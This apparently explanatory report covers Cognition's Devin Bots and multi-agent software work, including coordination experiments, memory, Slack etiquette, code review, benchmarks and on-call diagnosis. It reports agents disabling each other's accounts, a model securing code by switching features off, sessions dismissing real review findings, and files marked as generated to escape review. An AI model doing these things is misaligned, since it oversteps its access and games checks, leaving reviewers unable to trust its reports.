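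Newer models avoid many of the merge conflicts, though some do so by hardly working together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share while also working on each other's code.

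All the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people and had incomprehensible interfaces. In some runs Anthropic made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, which made little difference. The game experiment is the closest of these to a Bot with an open-ended goal, and its result is discouraging. But a Bot's user can at least look at a half-finished version and correct course, which nobody did during those 12 hours.

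Anthropic also tested Yan's main concern on a task that involved no coding. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact in favour of the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Dividing information among agents therefore still reduces accuracy, but it did so much less for the strongest model tested.

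Searching for security flaws suits a team better, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic let 45 agents running Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects, share a forum and review each other's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were in code that the independent agents weren't assigned, and within the assigned code the two methods found about as many flaws per token. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws. The team's main advantage was being able to choose where to search and specialise as it went, which is encouraging for a Bot like Software Factory that looks for many separate improvements.

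Agents with incompatible goals can do real damage. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, without knowing about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them and began to disable each other's accounts and shut down each other's programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98 percent of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Two Bots could have a milder conflict if a Product Engineer kept adding a feature that slowed a page and a Latency Optimizer kept removing it.

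*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in four simulated settings with shared resources, a single agent serving everyone achieved better results for the group than a separate agent for each person. When the separate agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and clearly stating the priorities helped. These results favour one Bot for a shared codebase over a personal Bot for every engineer, although the simulations used everyday tasks and simulated users.

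### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Much larger teams have succeeded in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. A researcher gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements and their dependencies. They could use the graph to see what was ready to prove next. The numbered plan for the Android app does the same job on a much smaller scale.

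In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes a second run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. They finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. The lead divided the problem and assigned the parts, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the first and took a third as many output tokens.

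Before the run began, people supplied 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also supplied the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. Once the agents had started, the only prompting was 19 automatic messages that told the lead how much time remained and encouraged it to continue. Agents checked each proof in Lean and submitted it to the main code, where a grader checked it again.

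The lead's job was much like a Bot's, and the run is good evidence that current models can keep a very large team working towards one goal for more than a day. It is weaker evidence for the benefit of adding agents. The second team finished about nine times sooner, but it also had a newer model and a head start, so the extra agents explain only part of the gain. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Martin and colleagues therefore gave every agent its own virtual machine, as Cognition does with Devin sessions.

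### What an exact checker changes

Yan's objection mostly doesn't apply to formal proofs. An agent needs only the statement of a result to use it in Lean, so it doesn't matter how another agent proved it. Two agents can work in completely different styles without doing any harm, unlike the agents that draw the background and the bird. Lean also rejects faulty proofs, so their errors can't spread to the work that depends on them.

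The goal was equally exact. For the first proof, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, the main library of proofs in Lean, so the agents couldn't have succeeded by proving something easier.

Nobody can write a complete automated check for "the Android app should match the iPhone app." Tests cover only the cases that whoever wrote them thought of, and in a Bot's project that may be an agent with the same misunderstanding as the agent that wrote the code.

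Vague requirements also allow solutions nobody wanted. Willison (2026) quotes a developer named Jacob, whose team had agents do much of the work on a game. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, everything stopped working, because the model had secured the vulnerable features by turning them off. A test that checked only for the reported vulnerabilities would have passed.

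Code can be correct and still be hard to maintain. In a walk-through of the September proof, Anthropic says that most of the proof's 13 million lines are machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. That hardly matters for checking whether the theorem has a valid proof, but it would be a serious problem in an app that engineers or other agents have to change later.

Some of the jobs Cognition suggests for Bots come closer to having an exact checker. A program can measure response times after every change or search for remaining uses of an old icon library. But a Bot could bring response times under 150 milliseconds by showing customers out-of-date results, so an engineer who sets a target like that also needs tests for unacceptable shortcuts.

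## How a Bot remembers a project and talks to people

An engineer might tell a Latency Optimizer on its first day never to speed up a page by showing customers out-of-date results, and the Bot will still need that rule in the third week. A language model's parameters don't change as it works, so anything it uses about a project has to be in the text the harness gives it. Without added memory, an agent loses everything it learned when a session closes, according to Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), a description of a developer workshop.

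A longer input wouldn't solve this. Suppose a Bot runs ten sessions a day and each leaves a record of 200,000 tokens. After three working weeks, it would have 30 million tokens of records, 30 times the limit of a model that accepts a million. Summaries of 500 tokens each would take up only 75,000, but a summary written on Monday could leave out something the Bot needs two weeks later. Anthropic's agents had this problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, and several attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

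### Where the history of a project lives

The fullest record is a paused session. When a conversation goes quiet, Devin's machine goes to sleep and the system keeps a snapshot of its working state, according to Cognition's *Devin's Slack Etiquette*, a post about how the company taught Devin to behave in Slack. A new message wakes the machine with its files and context intact. But each snapshot covers only one session, and if someone mentions Devin in a Slack thread whose session is too old to resume, Devin starts a new one.

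The kickflow Bot reads the project's open and closed pull requests every morning. Unlike a note, a pull request's status can't go out of date, because the code host always shows the current one. But pull requests often don't include the reasons for a decision. If somebody closes one without leaving a comment, the Bot can tell that the idea was rejected, but not whether it was bad or only badly timed.

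Cognition's documentation says Devin Memory saves a user's preferences, corrections and project lessons as notes that carry over from one session to the next. An administrator can turn it off, and a program that starts a session can turn it off for that session and its child sessions. This implies that child sessions can otherwise use saved notes, even though each starts with a clean context.

In an example from GitHub (2026), whose Copilot agents also save notes, an agent reviewing a pull request sees the version number "v2.1.4" change in a client file, a server file and a page of documentation. It can use its memory tool to record that the version numbers in all three must match. An agent that later changes only one of them might then catch the mistake. This is a good note because it affects future work and isn't obvious from any single file. An agent can also easily check it by comparing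 the three files.

### Getting a note back at the right moment

Cognition's summary of Memory doesn't specify whether Devin's harness puts notes into the model's input at the start of every session or the agent searches for them when it needs them. Teams can also put instructions in a file called AGENTS.md in the repository, and Devin receives its contents automatically, up to 16 KiB (roughly 2,500 words of English).

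An agent can load all its notes until they outgrow the available space. According to blume.codes, a programmer's blog, when a note falls outside the part that Anthropic's Claude Code loads, neither the agent nor the user learns that it is missing, because Claude Code can attach warnings only to old notes it has loaded.

Search has a different weakness, which is that it can miss a message that is relevant but worded differently from the query. Reynar (2026), in *Agents everywhere, memory nowhere*, gives the example of a shop's return policy. The message that changed the policy doesn't contain the words "return policy", so an agent looking for the policy finds the old announcement and acts on it. A person skimming the same results might notice the one that doesn't fit. Reynar is writing for a company that sells its own assistant, but the argument doesn't depend on that product. In the fitness-class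 app from earlier, a search for "refund deadline" could easily miss a note that "members can back out until the doors open".

Rules that must hold for months are probably safer in AGENTS.md than in a Bot's notes. People can read the file, and changes to it can go through pull requests.

### Dreaming

Cognition uses a process called Dreaming to keep notes organised, and for Bots it runs every night. For at least the first days after launch, it followed rules written for one person's memory, although a Bot works with many people. Cognition has since given Bots their own rules.

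The release note doesn't list the new rules, but Bots need them because their notes can come from several people. A personal memory mostly holds one user's habits, so a newer preference can normally replace an older one. A Bot's notes may include a designer's request, an engineer's objection to it and a manager's decision between them. A process that keeps only the newest note may keep the engineer's objection instead of the manager's decision.

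OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for similar features. Anthropic's version goes through past transcripts in batches and turns them into structured notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents a new memory system for ChatGPT as a response to problems with staleness, correctness and scale that the company saw over several years and hundreds of millions of users. Outdated notes are evidently a problem even for OpenAI, which has far more experience with memory than Cognition has with Bots.

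jc-aiwiki, a summary of a May 2026 talk by an Anthropic product manager, reports that first-pass mistakes at the Japanese company Rakuten fell by 90 percent with memory. Anthropic sells the feature, and the figure is for its own agents rather than Devin. A drop that large is most plausible when an agent does similar jobs repeatedly and can avoid errors it has already made. A Bot that fixes slow database queries every morning is therefore more likely to see such a drop than one that builds a new Android app, which will meet many of its problems for the first time.

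Tidying also can't correct a false note. blume.codes calls dreaming "consolidation, not verification", and describes notebooks that fill up over weeks with contradictory corrections, fixes for deleted files and words like "yesterday" that no longer mean anything. Suppose a Bot has three notes that give the cancellation deadline as two hours, and the company has since changed it to four. A process that merges duplicates will turn the three notes into one tidy note that is just as wrong and looks more authoritative.

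A date and a source make it easier to tell when to distrust a note. The Bot can check a note about code against the code. A note about a product decision may have nothing to be checked against, in which case the Bot has to ask the person who made the decision.

### What wakes a Bot

A Bot doesn't run between jobs. Cognition's documentation and release notes describe several ways to start or resume its work, some of which are general Devin features that a Bot's sessions share.

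| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| A person writes or calls | A colleague mentions the Bot in Slack |
| A scheduled time arrives | kickflow's Bot starts its patrol at six in the morning |
| A reminder falls due | Devin has told itself to look at a long test run again tomorrow |
| Something changes in another service | Someone assigns an issue on GitHub or adds an emoji to a Slack message |
| An open pull request needs attention | A reviewer comments, CI fails or a merge conflict appears |

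A reminder belongs to a particular piece of work, unlike an automation, which is a standing rule such as "every weekday at six". Without a reminder, a session waiting for an answer could sleep until somebody happened to write to it.

An automation can also have a filter in which a language model reads each event and decides whether it deserves a response. That saves the team from writing exact rules for vague conditions like "a customer seems to be reporting a bug". But if the model wrongly dismisses a bug report, the automation starts no session and sends no message, so nothing alerts the team to the mistake.

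When Cognition first let Devin watch a channel, a dozen related messages about an unreliable deployment started a dozen sessions, each investigating in its own thread. Cognition then gave every watched channel a long-running triage agent with a scratchpad of open issues. For each new message, the agent decides whether it is a new problem, another symptom of one already on the list, or nothing that needs action. This single-purpose memory probably works better than general notes would because the agent consults it for every message.

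### One Bot, several colleagues

A Bot can have its own Slack app and handle, separate from @Devin, so a team can mention the Bot responsible for a job or send it a direct message. People can also write to it in the web app, which has an overview page showing every Bot and its sessions. They can text it over iMessage, call it or add it to a group chat. An engineer away from a computer can settle a question by text while the Bot's sessions keep running in the cloud.

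Some of this probably came from the Interaction Company, whose acquisition Cognition announced in "Welcoming The Interaction Company" on July 23, 2026, less than four months before it launched Bots. Shao reports that Bots incorporate the startup's technology but doesn't name the parts. Texting is the most likely contribution, since people use the startup's assistant, Poke, mainly by text message, and Shao mentions the technology right after saying that several colleagues can share a Bot over iMessage. The memory and the Slack behaviour more clearly come from Devin itself, which had been working in Slack for a year before Cognition wrote its etiquette post.

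That post includes a thread from Cognition's workspace in which several people share one Devin. An employee named Aidan reports that session titles get cut off when all the panels are open. Devin replies within a minute that it is investigating. One colleague says thanks, and another asks for the fix to look good on mobile. Devin answers neither, but two minutes later it posts a pull request that covers mobile too, with a video of the fix, and tags a reviewer. A fourth colleague asks for the full title to appear on hover, and the reviewer asks for the title to stop jumping around when panels open and close. Devin makes both changes and reports them in a single message.

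All the requests in that thread were compatible, and everyone could see them. Long sessions can outgrow a thread, which is one reason for Slack Code, a feature that gives a coding agent its own channel. Nuñez (2026) reported in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* that the feature launched on August 20 with Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and an agent from Vercel. Until then, most work with coding agents had been between one person and one agent, where nobody else could see it. In a code channel, the whole team can follow the agent's actions, see whether it is working, blocked or done, and give it instructions without mentioning it by name.

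Private channels can again hide some instructions from the rest of the team. If a product manager texts a Bot to match the iPhone app exactly, and a designer tells it in Slack to follow Android conventions, the Bot may be the only one that has both instructions. It could follow the latest instruction, defer to the more senior person, or look for a compromise, but any of these could be wrong. The best response would usually be to post both instructions together where both people can read them. A team can make this more likely by naming one decision-maker for each Bot and telling the Bot to post any decision from a text or call in the shared channel.

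### When Devin stays silent

Cognition has published the instructions Devin receives whenever it starts working in Slack, which begin with "Silence is your default". Devin is told that almost none of the messages it sees are meant for it, and that it should reply only if it can add something that isn't already in the thread. Cognition also warns it that "a wrong or unnecessary reply costs more than any number of skipped messages".

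The ranking solved a problem with earlier wording. Cognition had attached a note to each message asking Devin to consider whether the person might be talking to someone else, and to contribute only if needed. The note gave the model no way to decide in doubtful cases, and a model trained to answer questions tends to answer. Under the ranking, an unnecessary reply is the worse mistake, so Devin should say nothing when in doubt.

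Better instructions weren't enough, because the harness required Devin to report back before its machine could go to sleep. That makes sense when one person is waiting for a result, but it forced Devin to post in busy threads too. Cognition changed the harness so that a run could end without a message. The harness also keeps the repeated notes from piling up in the session's context, where dozens of identical warnings might distract the model from the conversation.

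Devin uses emoji instead of short status messages. It adds a pair of eyes to each message it picks up in a watched channel, and removes them when it has results to report or decides that no action is needed. The eyes appear before any model has read the message, so they confirm only that it has arrived. Someone who takes them as agreement to do the work may wait for a result when Devin is about to dismiss the request. If someone reacts to one of Devin's messages with a thumbs-down, the session receives it as feedback.

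People can also overrule Devin's judgement. If somebody writes "be quiet", "stop" or "shut up", the harness treats it as a command and stops passing Devin messages from that thread until someone mentions @Devin. A team can set Devin to stay in a thread but respond only to messages that tag it.

Cognition says that people trusted Devin more once it talked less, but its post gives no measurements of this. The claim is plausible for the situation the instructions address, where people are mostly talking to each other and a skipped message does little harm. But when a Bot can't continue without an answer, its silence can delay the work by days.

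### From a blocked decision to resumed work

Suppose the Bot building the Android version of the fitness app needs to know what will replace Apple Pay. It posts the question in the project's Slack thread and tags the product manager. It can find the right account because Devin keeps a phonebook that links each member's accounts in Slack, on the code host and in trackers such as Jira and Linear. A useful question would give the options, the Bot's recommendation and the work that is on hold until someone answers.

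The sessions building the other screens continue. The booking session has nothing left to do, so its machine goes to sleep, and a "zzz" emoji in Slack shows that it is asleep. The Bot sets a reminder for the next morning in case nobody replies.

That afternoon the product manager chooses Google Pay. The reply wakes the session, with its half-finished screen still intact. The payment service requires an access key, so Devin sends a request card with step-by-step instructions for getting one. An engineer supplies the key, and the session writes the payment code and opens its pull request. The Bot should also save a note of the decision, with the date, the reason and the product manager's name, because sessions that start next month will need it.

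The app is invented, but Cognition documents the phonebook, the sleeping machine, the reminders and the request cards as features of Devin. The Bot decides how to word the question and what to put in the note.

The answer can also fail to reach the Bot. If the session has moved from the thread to a code channel, Slack shows a notice of the move in the old thread, but later replies there don't reach Devin. Replies in a muted thread don't reach it either, unless they mention @Devin. A colleague who knows the answer may also lack permission to instruct the session. In each case the product manager believes the matter is settled, while the Bot is still waiting. The morning reminder limits the damage if the Bot asks again where people will see it.

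### How often to ask

A Bot that asks about everything turns its users back into the coordinators it was supposed to replace, and one that never asks makes product decisions for them. Let p be the chance that the Bot's own guess is wrong, R the time needed to redo the work after a wrong guess, and Q the time that a question costs the person who answers. Asking is worthwhile when

**p × R > Q**

If an interruption takes ten minutes and choosing the wrong payment service would waste five hours, the Bot should ask whenever it estimates more than about a 3 percent chance that it is wrong. It should guess the wording of a button if changing it takes two minutes. Estimating the chance of error is hard because a Bot working from an outdated note may be confident and not ask.

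Grouping questions lowers Q. When Devin needs several things of the same kind at once, such as credentials or approvals, it puts them on one card. People can answer some requests in Slack with an Approve or Deny button. Somebody who answers six requests together loses concentration once instead of six times. But a Bot that waits until it has six questions may leave a session idle for half a day, so it makes sense to immediately send the questions that block work and group the rest.

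The kickflow Bot's first round looks sensible by this standard, because the engineer might have information the Bot lacked on both of the questions it put in its Inbox. A harder test would come several weeks in, when the Bot has notes from many such answers and has to judge which still apply.

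## How code is tested, reviewed and watched in production

A Bot settles most small questions without asking anyone, so people often first see its decisions in the finished code. Suppose the Bot is adding the iPhone app's new waiting list to the Android fitness app. When a customer gives up a place in a full class, the first person on the list should get it. Suppose also that one session writes all the code and puts it in a single pull request.

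### From the first test to the merge

The session first tests the code on its own cloud machine. It writes a test in which one customer cancels and another gets the place, and it corrects the code until that test passes. Then it opens the pull request, and CI builds the app from scratch and runs the team's test suite. A clean build can reveal problems that didn't appear on the session's machine, such as a file that the new code needs but the pull request doesn't include.

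Devin Review, Cognition's automatic code reviewer, also reads the change. According to its documentation, *Devin Review*, it reports likely bugs, security problems and "flags", which are questions or notes about the code. In new accounts, it reviews every pull request a Devin session opens, and again each time the session adds code. These later reviews usually cover only the new changes and whether they fixed the earlier findings. A team can put guidance in a file called REVIEW.md, for example to ask for extra care with payments.

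Cognition argues in *Introducing Security in Devin Review* for checking every pull request automatically because the amount of code grows faster than a team's capacity to review it. The argument is stronger for Bots than for single sessions, since one Bot can have many sessions writing code at once.

Once CI passes and the session has dealt with any review comments, Devin can try out the app. Cognition's *Testing and Recordings* describes how it starts the app, logs in and plans a test of the most important path through the new feature. It sends the plan to the user, who can correct it. Cognition's *Computer Use* explains how Devin then carries out the plan. It looks at a screenshot, clicks or types something, takes another screenshot to see the result, and repeats. It records the screen as it works, and the finished video zooms in on clicks, slows down at labelled moments and shortens the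 waits. Cognition wants a reviewer to watch the video, think "yep, it works" and merge.

For the waiting list, the video might show one customer cancelling and another getting the place. It would reveal a button hidden behind the keyboard, which an ordinary test could easily miss, but not what happens when two customers cancel at the same moment. Devin chooses which steps to take, so the recording is closer to a demonstration than an attempt to break the feature. Cognition recommends test suites and CI for more exhaustive testing.

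By default, someone has to press Devin's "Test the app" button to start this test, unless they have approved testing in advance. Sessions started by automations used to skip the test, but Cognition has since given them the button too. Advance approval makes more sense for these sessions, because nobody may be there to press the button when a Bot starts work at six in the morning. An engineer can also ask Devin to test, and one of the requests Wu suggested to Shao was for a video of a Bot testing its work.

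A person then decides whether to merge, unless the team has delegated that decision. The reviewer can easily misread the check that Devin Review adds beside the CI results, because by default it passes as soon as the review is complete, whatever the review found. A team can choose a stricter condition, such as having no findings. Even then, a failed check blocks a merge only if the team has made the check a requirement in the repository's rules.

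Cognition is also testing Autoapprover, a feature that can replace the human reviewer for selected pull requests. It assesses whether a change does what its author intended, whether it keeps the code maintainable, and whether it could cause a security or reliability incident, then either approves the change or leaves it for a person. Autoapprover doesn't merge code itself, but its approval can be the last requirement for an automatic merge, so code may reach the main version before anybody has read it. Teams can first run it in "shadow mode", where it posts verdicts without approving anything. Comparing those verdicts with the engineers' own decisions for a few weeks would be a sensible precaution.

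### Findings go to the session first

Suppose Devin Review finds two problems in the waiting list code. If two customers cancel at the same moment, the server offers both places to the same person. It also lets any signed-in customer remove somebody else from the list.

On GitHub, these findings go to the session that opened the pull request before anyone sees them as comments. The session can be running or asleep, but its owner must have automatic fixes turned on. The session fixes each finding, dismisses it as invalid or leaves it for a person. Devin then posts one review that lists the fixes, with separate comments for the findings that still need attention. Dismissed findings don't appear on the pull request, but they remain in the Bugs tab of Devin Review, under "Invalidated". If no running or sleeping session opened the pull request, or if automatic fixes are off, Devin Review posts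 its findings there for people to handle.

Reviewers have a much shorter discussion to follow because the session has already changed the code. They don't have to read a comment about the simultaneous cancellations, wait for a fix and check back later. The review still lists the problem among the fixes, which can be useful because five fixed bugs in one small file may be a sign of a bad design.

But the reviewer may never learn that the session wrongly dismissed a finding. For example, the session might dismiss the second finding because the server already checks that customers are signed in, even though it doesn't check that they are removing themselves and not someone else. On GitHub, the reviewer sees a passing check, a fixed bug and a video of the feature working. Nothing on the page shows the security problem that Devin Review found.

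This arrangement lets the agent that wrote the code make the final decision on many criticisms of it. That is reasonable for a complaint about a variable name, but much riskier for a security finding. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading the dismissed security findings in the Bugs tab before merging, which should usually be a short list.

A finding that the session marks as fixed can also be a problem if the session only turned off the vulnerable feature, as GPT-6 Astra did in Willison's example.

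A session can exempt its own files from Devin Review's ordinary analysis by marking them as generated in .gitattributes, a settings file that teams use to label program-generated code. Devin Review counts the changed lines in files marked this way but doesn't analyse them. It reads the version of .gitattributes in the pull request, so the marking takes effect in that same review. An agent might do this innocently, to keep a long file from cluttering the comparison. Cognition has prevented this for Autoapprover and for custom reviewers, which are checks that a team writes itself, by having them use only markings that existed before the pull request.

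Cognition's documentation doesn't give the share of bugs that Devin Review finds or how often sessions dismiss real ones. Customers can see how many findings their sessions fixed and dismissed, but not how many of the dismissed findings were real bugs. An engineer would have to check a sample of them by hand to estimate that.

### Why small error rates matter in a large project

Checks matter more for a Bot than for a single session because a Bot's project has more pieces that can go wrong. Let e be the chance that a piece contains an error, c the share of errors that the checks catch and fix, and n the number of pieces. If the errors are independent, the chance that every piece ends up right is

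**(1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ**

Suppose a project has 20 pieces, each with a 97 percent chance of being right. Without checks, the chance that all 20 are right is 54 percent. Checks that fix 80 percent of the errors cut the error rate for each piece from 3 percent to 0.6 percent, which raises the chance that all 20 are right to 89 percent.

| Pieces | No checks | One check that fixes 80% of errors | Two such checks, independent of each other |
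|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 89% | 98% |
| 50 | 22% | 74% | 94% |
| 100 | 5% | 55% | 89% |

A project of 100 pieces with one check does about as well as an unchecked project of 20. A Bot that works for months could easily exceed 100 pieces, so checks that seem good enough in the first week may not be later.

The 80 percent figure has to cover the whole process, including how the session responds to Devin Review's findings. If Devin Review found 90 percent of the errors and the session wrongly dismissed one in nine of those findings, the process would fix 80 percent of the errors.

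The 97 percent is an assumption, and the calculation treats every error as equally bad, even though an error in the shared data types can break several screens while one in the wording of a button hardly matters. The figures are useful mainly for showing how quickly small risks add up.

### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

Errors in a Bot's project may not be independent, since many pieces can depend on the same brief. Compared with independent errors, this can make a perfect result more likely but failures much more damaging. In the extreme case, the brief and all 20 pieces are right 97 percent of the time, and every piece is wrong the other 3 percent.

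Review catches fewer errors when the writer and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of errors get past both, and a project of 20 pieces is completely right 98 percent of the time. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing, and the project is completely right 89 percent of the time, the same as with one reviewer.

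Language models learn from much of the same public code, so two models may both miss an unusual fault. Using models from different companies probably helps, but it can't remove the overlap. The writer and reviewer can also rely on the same faulty instructions, since the sessions and Devin Review both read AGENTS.md. If that file gives an outdated cancellation deadline, the session will write the wrong rule, and Devin Review may confirm that the code follows the instructions.

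Devin Review is more likely to catch an oversight, such as a case the session left out, than a wrong assumption. To catch a wrong assumption, the team needs a check that doesn't depend on it, such as a test an engineer writes from the company's published terms.

### FrontierCode and the standard for mergeable code

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark checks for mistakes that a narrow test can miss. *Introducing FrontierCode* presented the original version, in which open-source maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project's code) wrote tasks from their own repositories and set the conditions for accepting a solution. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version on October 27, with tasks from 55 percent more repositories. More than 20 maintainers worked on it, each spending over 40 hours per task.

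Many coding benchmarks specify their requirements exactly. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, is to replace part of a software library with a version at least 5,000 times faster, and the instructions list what the agent can leave out. FrontierCode's requests are less formal, and the agent has to work out some requirements from the existing code, such as following the project's conventions, reusing its components and writing tests that would catch a real bug.

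The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one part of a program and a closely related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. In the fitness app, an agent that corrects the cancellation deadline on the booking screen should also check the timetable.

A maintainer's criteria can include "blocking" ones, which a solution must meet to be worth merging. A solution that fails any of these scores zero, and any other solution's score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5 percent.

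| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

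These are launch scores, with each model at its best level of reasoning effort. Opus 5.5's 45.5 percent is an average score, not the share of its solutions that were mergeable. A failed solution gets zero and a passing one gets at most 100 percent, so at least 45.5 percent of its solutions passed. If the passing solutions averaged 80 percent, for example, about 57 percent passed.

Cognition sells Devin and also runs the benchmark, so it has a conflict of interest. The results don't obviously favour the company, though. Its own model, SWE-2, ranked third among these eight on the earlier version but sixth on the new one, with less than half its earlier score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the earlier benchmark but takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

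FrontierCode's standard may be higher than the one many teams use, and some code that people had already merged would probably lose marks on it. In 80 percent of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change in the original project, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding subtle faults in the originals. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability in the original code, which Cognition reported to the project.

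A Bot's result could also be better than the model's score because Devin Review can find a problem, the session can fix it and a person can answer questions. But a solution to a FrontierCode task doesn't have to fit the work of 20 other sessions. The benchmark is good evidence that strong models still miss unstated requirements in difficult work, but it can't provide an error rate for the calculation above.

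### Devin Oncall and faults in live systems

Some faults appear only after a release, when thousands of people use the software at once, so engineering teams usually have somebody on call to deal with them. *Introducing Auto-Triage* describes a feature Cognition built for this work, with which Devin could investigate an alert, find the right person to tell and sometimes propose a fix. Cognition then released Devin Oncall, a fuller product for the same job, in October.

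Suppose the fitness app's waiting list goes live on a Friday, and the app slows down the next morning because an advertising email has sent ten times the usual number of customers to the timetable. An agent that stops at the first plausible explanation will blame the new feature and remove it, and the app will stay slow.

Rachleff and colleagues say agents still tend to stop too soon in this way. Devin Oncall therefore runs a second agent alongside the investigator to look for mistakes in its reasoning, such as treating a coincidence as a cause or ignoring contradictory measurements. The investigator still decides what to examine next. In the example, the second agent should point out that the slowdown began hours after the release but only minutes after the email.

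Cognition reports that Devin Oncall scored 100 percent on SREGym, a test for agents that diagnose and repair live systems. *SREGym* (2026), a paper from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the University of Toronto and Arizona State University, describes the test, in which researchers run realistic cloud software and deliberately break parts of it while adding unrelated disturbances. Some failures are hard to stop even after the trigger has gone, for example because thousands of programs keep retrying their requests and overload the server again. The full benchmark has 90 problems.

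The 100 percent score is for SREGym-Lite, a selection of 17 faults. To succeed, the agent must identify the cause and repair the system in the same run. Cognition ran the evaluation itself. Devin Oncall repaired every fault when it used either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. With GPT-6.1 Sol it reached 94.1 percent, equivalent to missing one fault.

Seventeen faults are too few to show that an agent is nearly perfect. An agent that repairs 90 percent of such faults would have about a one in six chance of repairing all 17 in a single run. Repeating the test would reduce the role of luck, but it wouldn't add new kinds of fault.

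A competing product, CloudThinker, also reached 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra, so the model probably accounts for much of the result, although Cognition says Devin Oncall repaired the faults fastest. The test can no longer separate the best products by success rate. Rachleff and colleagues describe it as a test of contained systems, and say that investigations at real companies involve old, complicated software and huge amounts of data.

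Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* suggests that diagnosis can be much harder. Traversal, which sells AI for on-call work, built the benchmark with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia University. It has 1,079 incidents in a system of 19 connected services, with 50 gigabytes of measurements and logs to search. The best models identified the root cause 25 percent of the time, and models gave an implausible cause in up to 40 percent of incidents. Traversal benefits if customers think general-purpose models are bad at this work, and the figures are for models rather than Devin Oncall. Still, the gap between 25 and 100 percent is a good reason not to apply the SREGym result to every production system.

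Customers report good results on their own systems. At AngelList, an investment platform, Devin Oncall identified root causes 3.5 times as often as the company's own tool and handled half of the incidents without help. Since Devin Oncall's success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, the older tool identified the root cause in at most 29 percent of cases, so it may have been a weak baseline. Reducto says Devin noticed a worrying pattern across several alerts and opened an incident long before the company's production alarms went off. This example is more impressive because nobody had asked about the problem, but it is a single case.

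A wrong diagnosis can cause problems even when the repair seems to work. If an engineer removes the waiting list just as the rush from the email is ending, the app recovers and the diagnosis looks correct. The Bot may then spend a week rewriting a feature that had nothing wrong with it, and the next advertising email will slow the app down again.

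## How Bots choose models and what the work costs

A Bot that spends a week rewriting a feature that already works also costs money. The cost depends on how many sessions the Bot starts, how much work each one does and which language models the sessions use.

Shao reports that a Bot selects suitable models for planning, design and computer use, and gives routine code to faster, cheaper ones. For the fitness app's waiting list, a strong model might decide how to store the list and what should happen when two customers cancel at once. Another might lay out the screen, and one that reads screenshots well could click through the finished feature. The server calls follow a pattern already in the code, so a cheap model can probably write them.

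Cognition says it evaluates models on more than 100 categories of software engineering task, but it hasn't published which model a Bot uses for which job. It also trains small models for narrow jobs, including SWE-check, a bug detector it developed with Applied Compute. Cognition says SWE-check matched Claude Opus 4.6 on internal tests while running about ten times faster.

### Adaptive and Fusion

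Devin has two systems for mixing models. Cognition describes Adaptive as a router that selects the best model for each task, and Fusion as a strong lead model paired with a cheaper "sidekick". The documentation covers Adaptive under the command-line version of Devin. Fusion is also a mode for cloud sessions, so it is probably more relevant to Bots.

The difficulty of a task is hard to judge from the request. The sales tax bug at the start of this account looks like a one-line fix, but that fix breaks refunds. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk at its 2026 World's Fair, Walden Yan argued that routing has to follow the whole session because a small model may not detect when a task is beyond its ability. Fusion therefore keeps a strong model supervising even when the cheaper one does the work.

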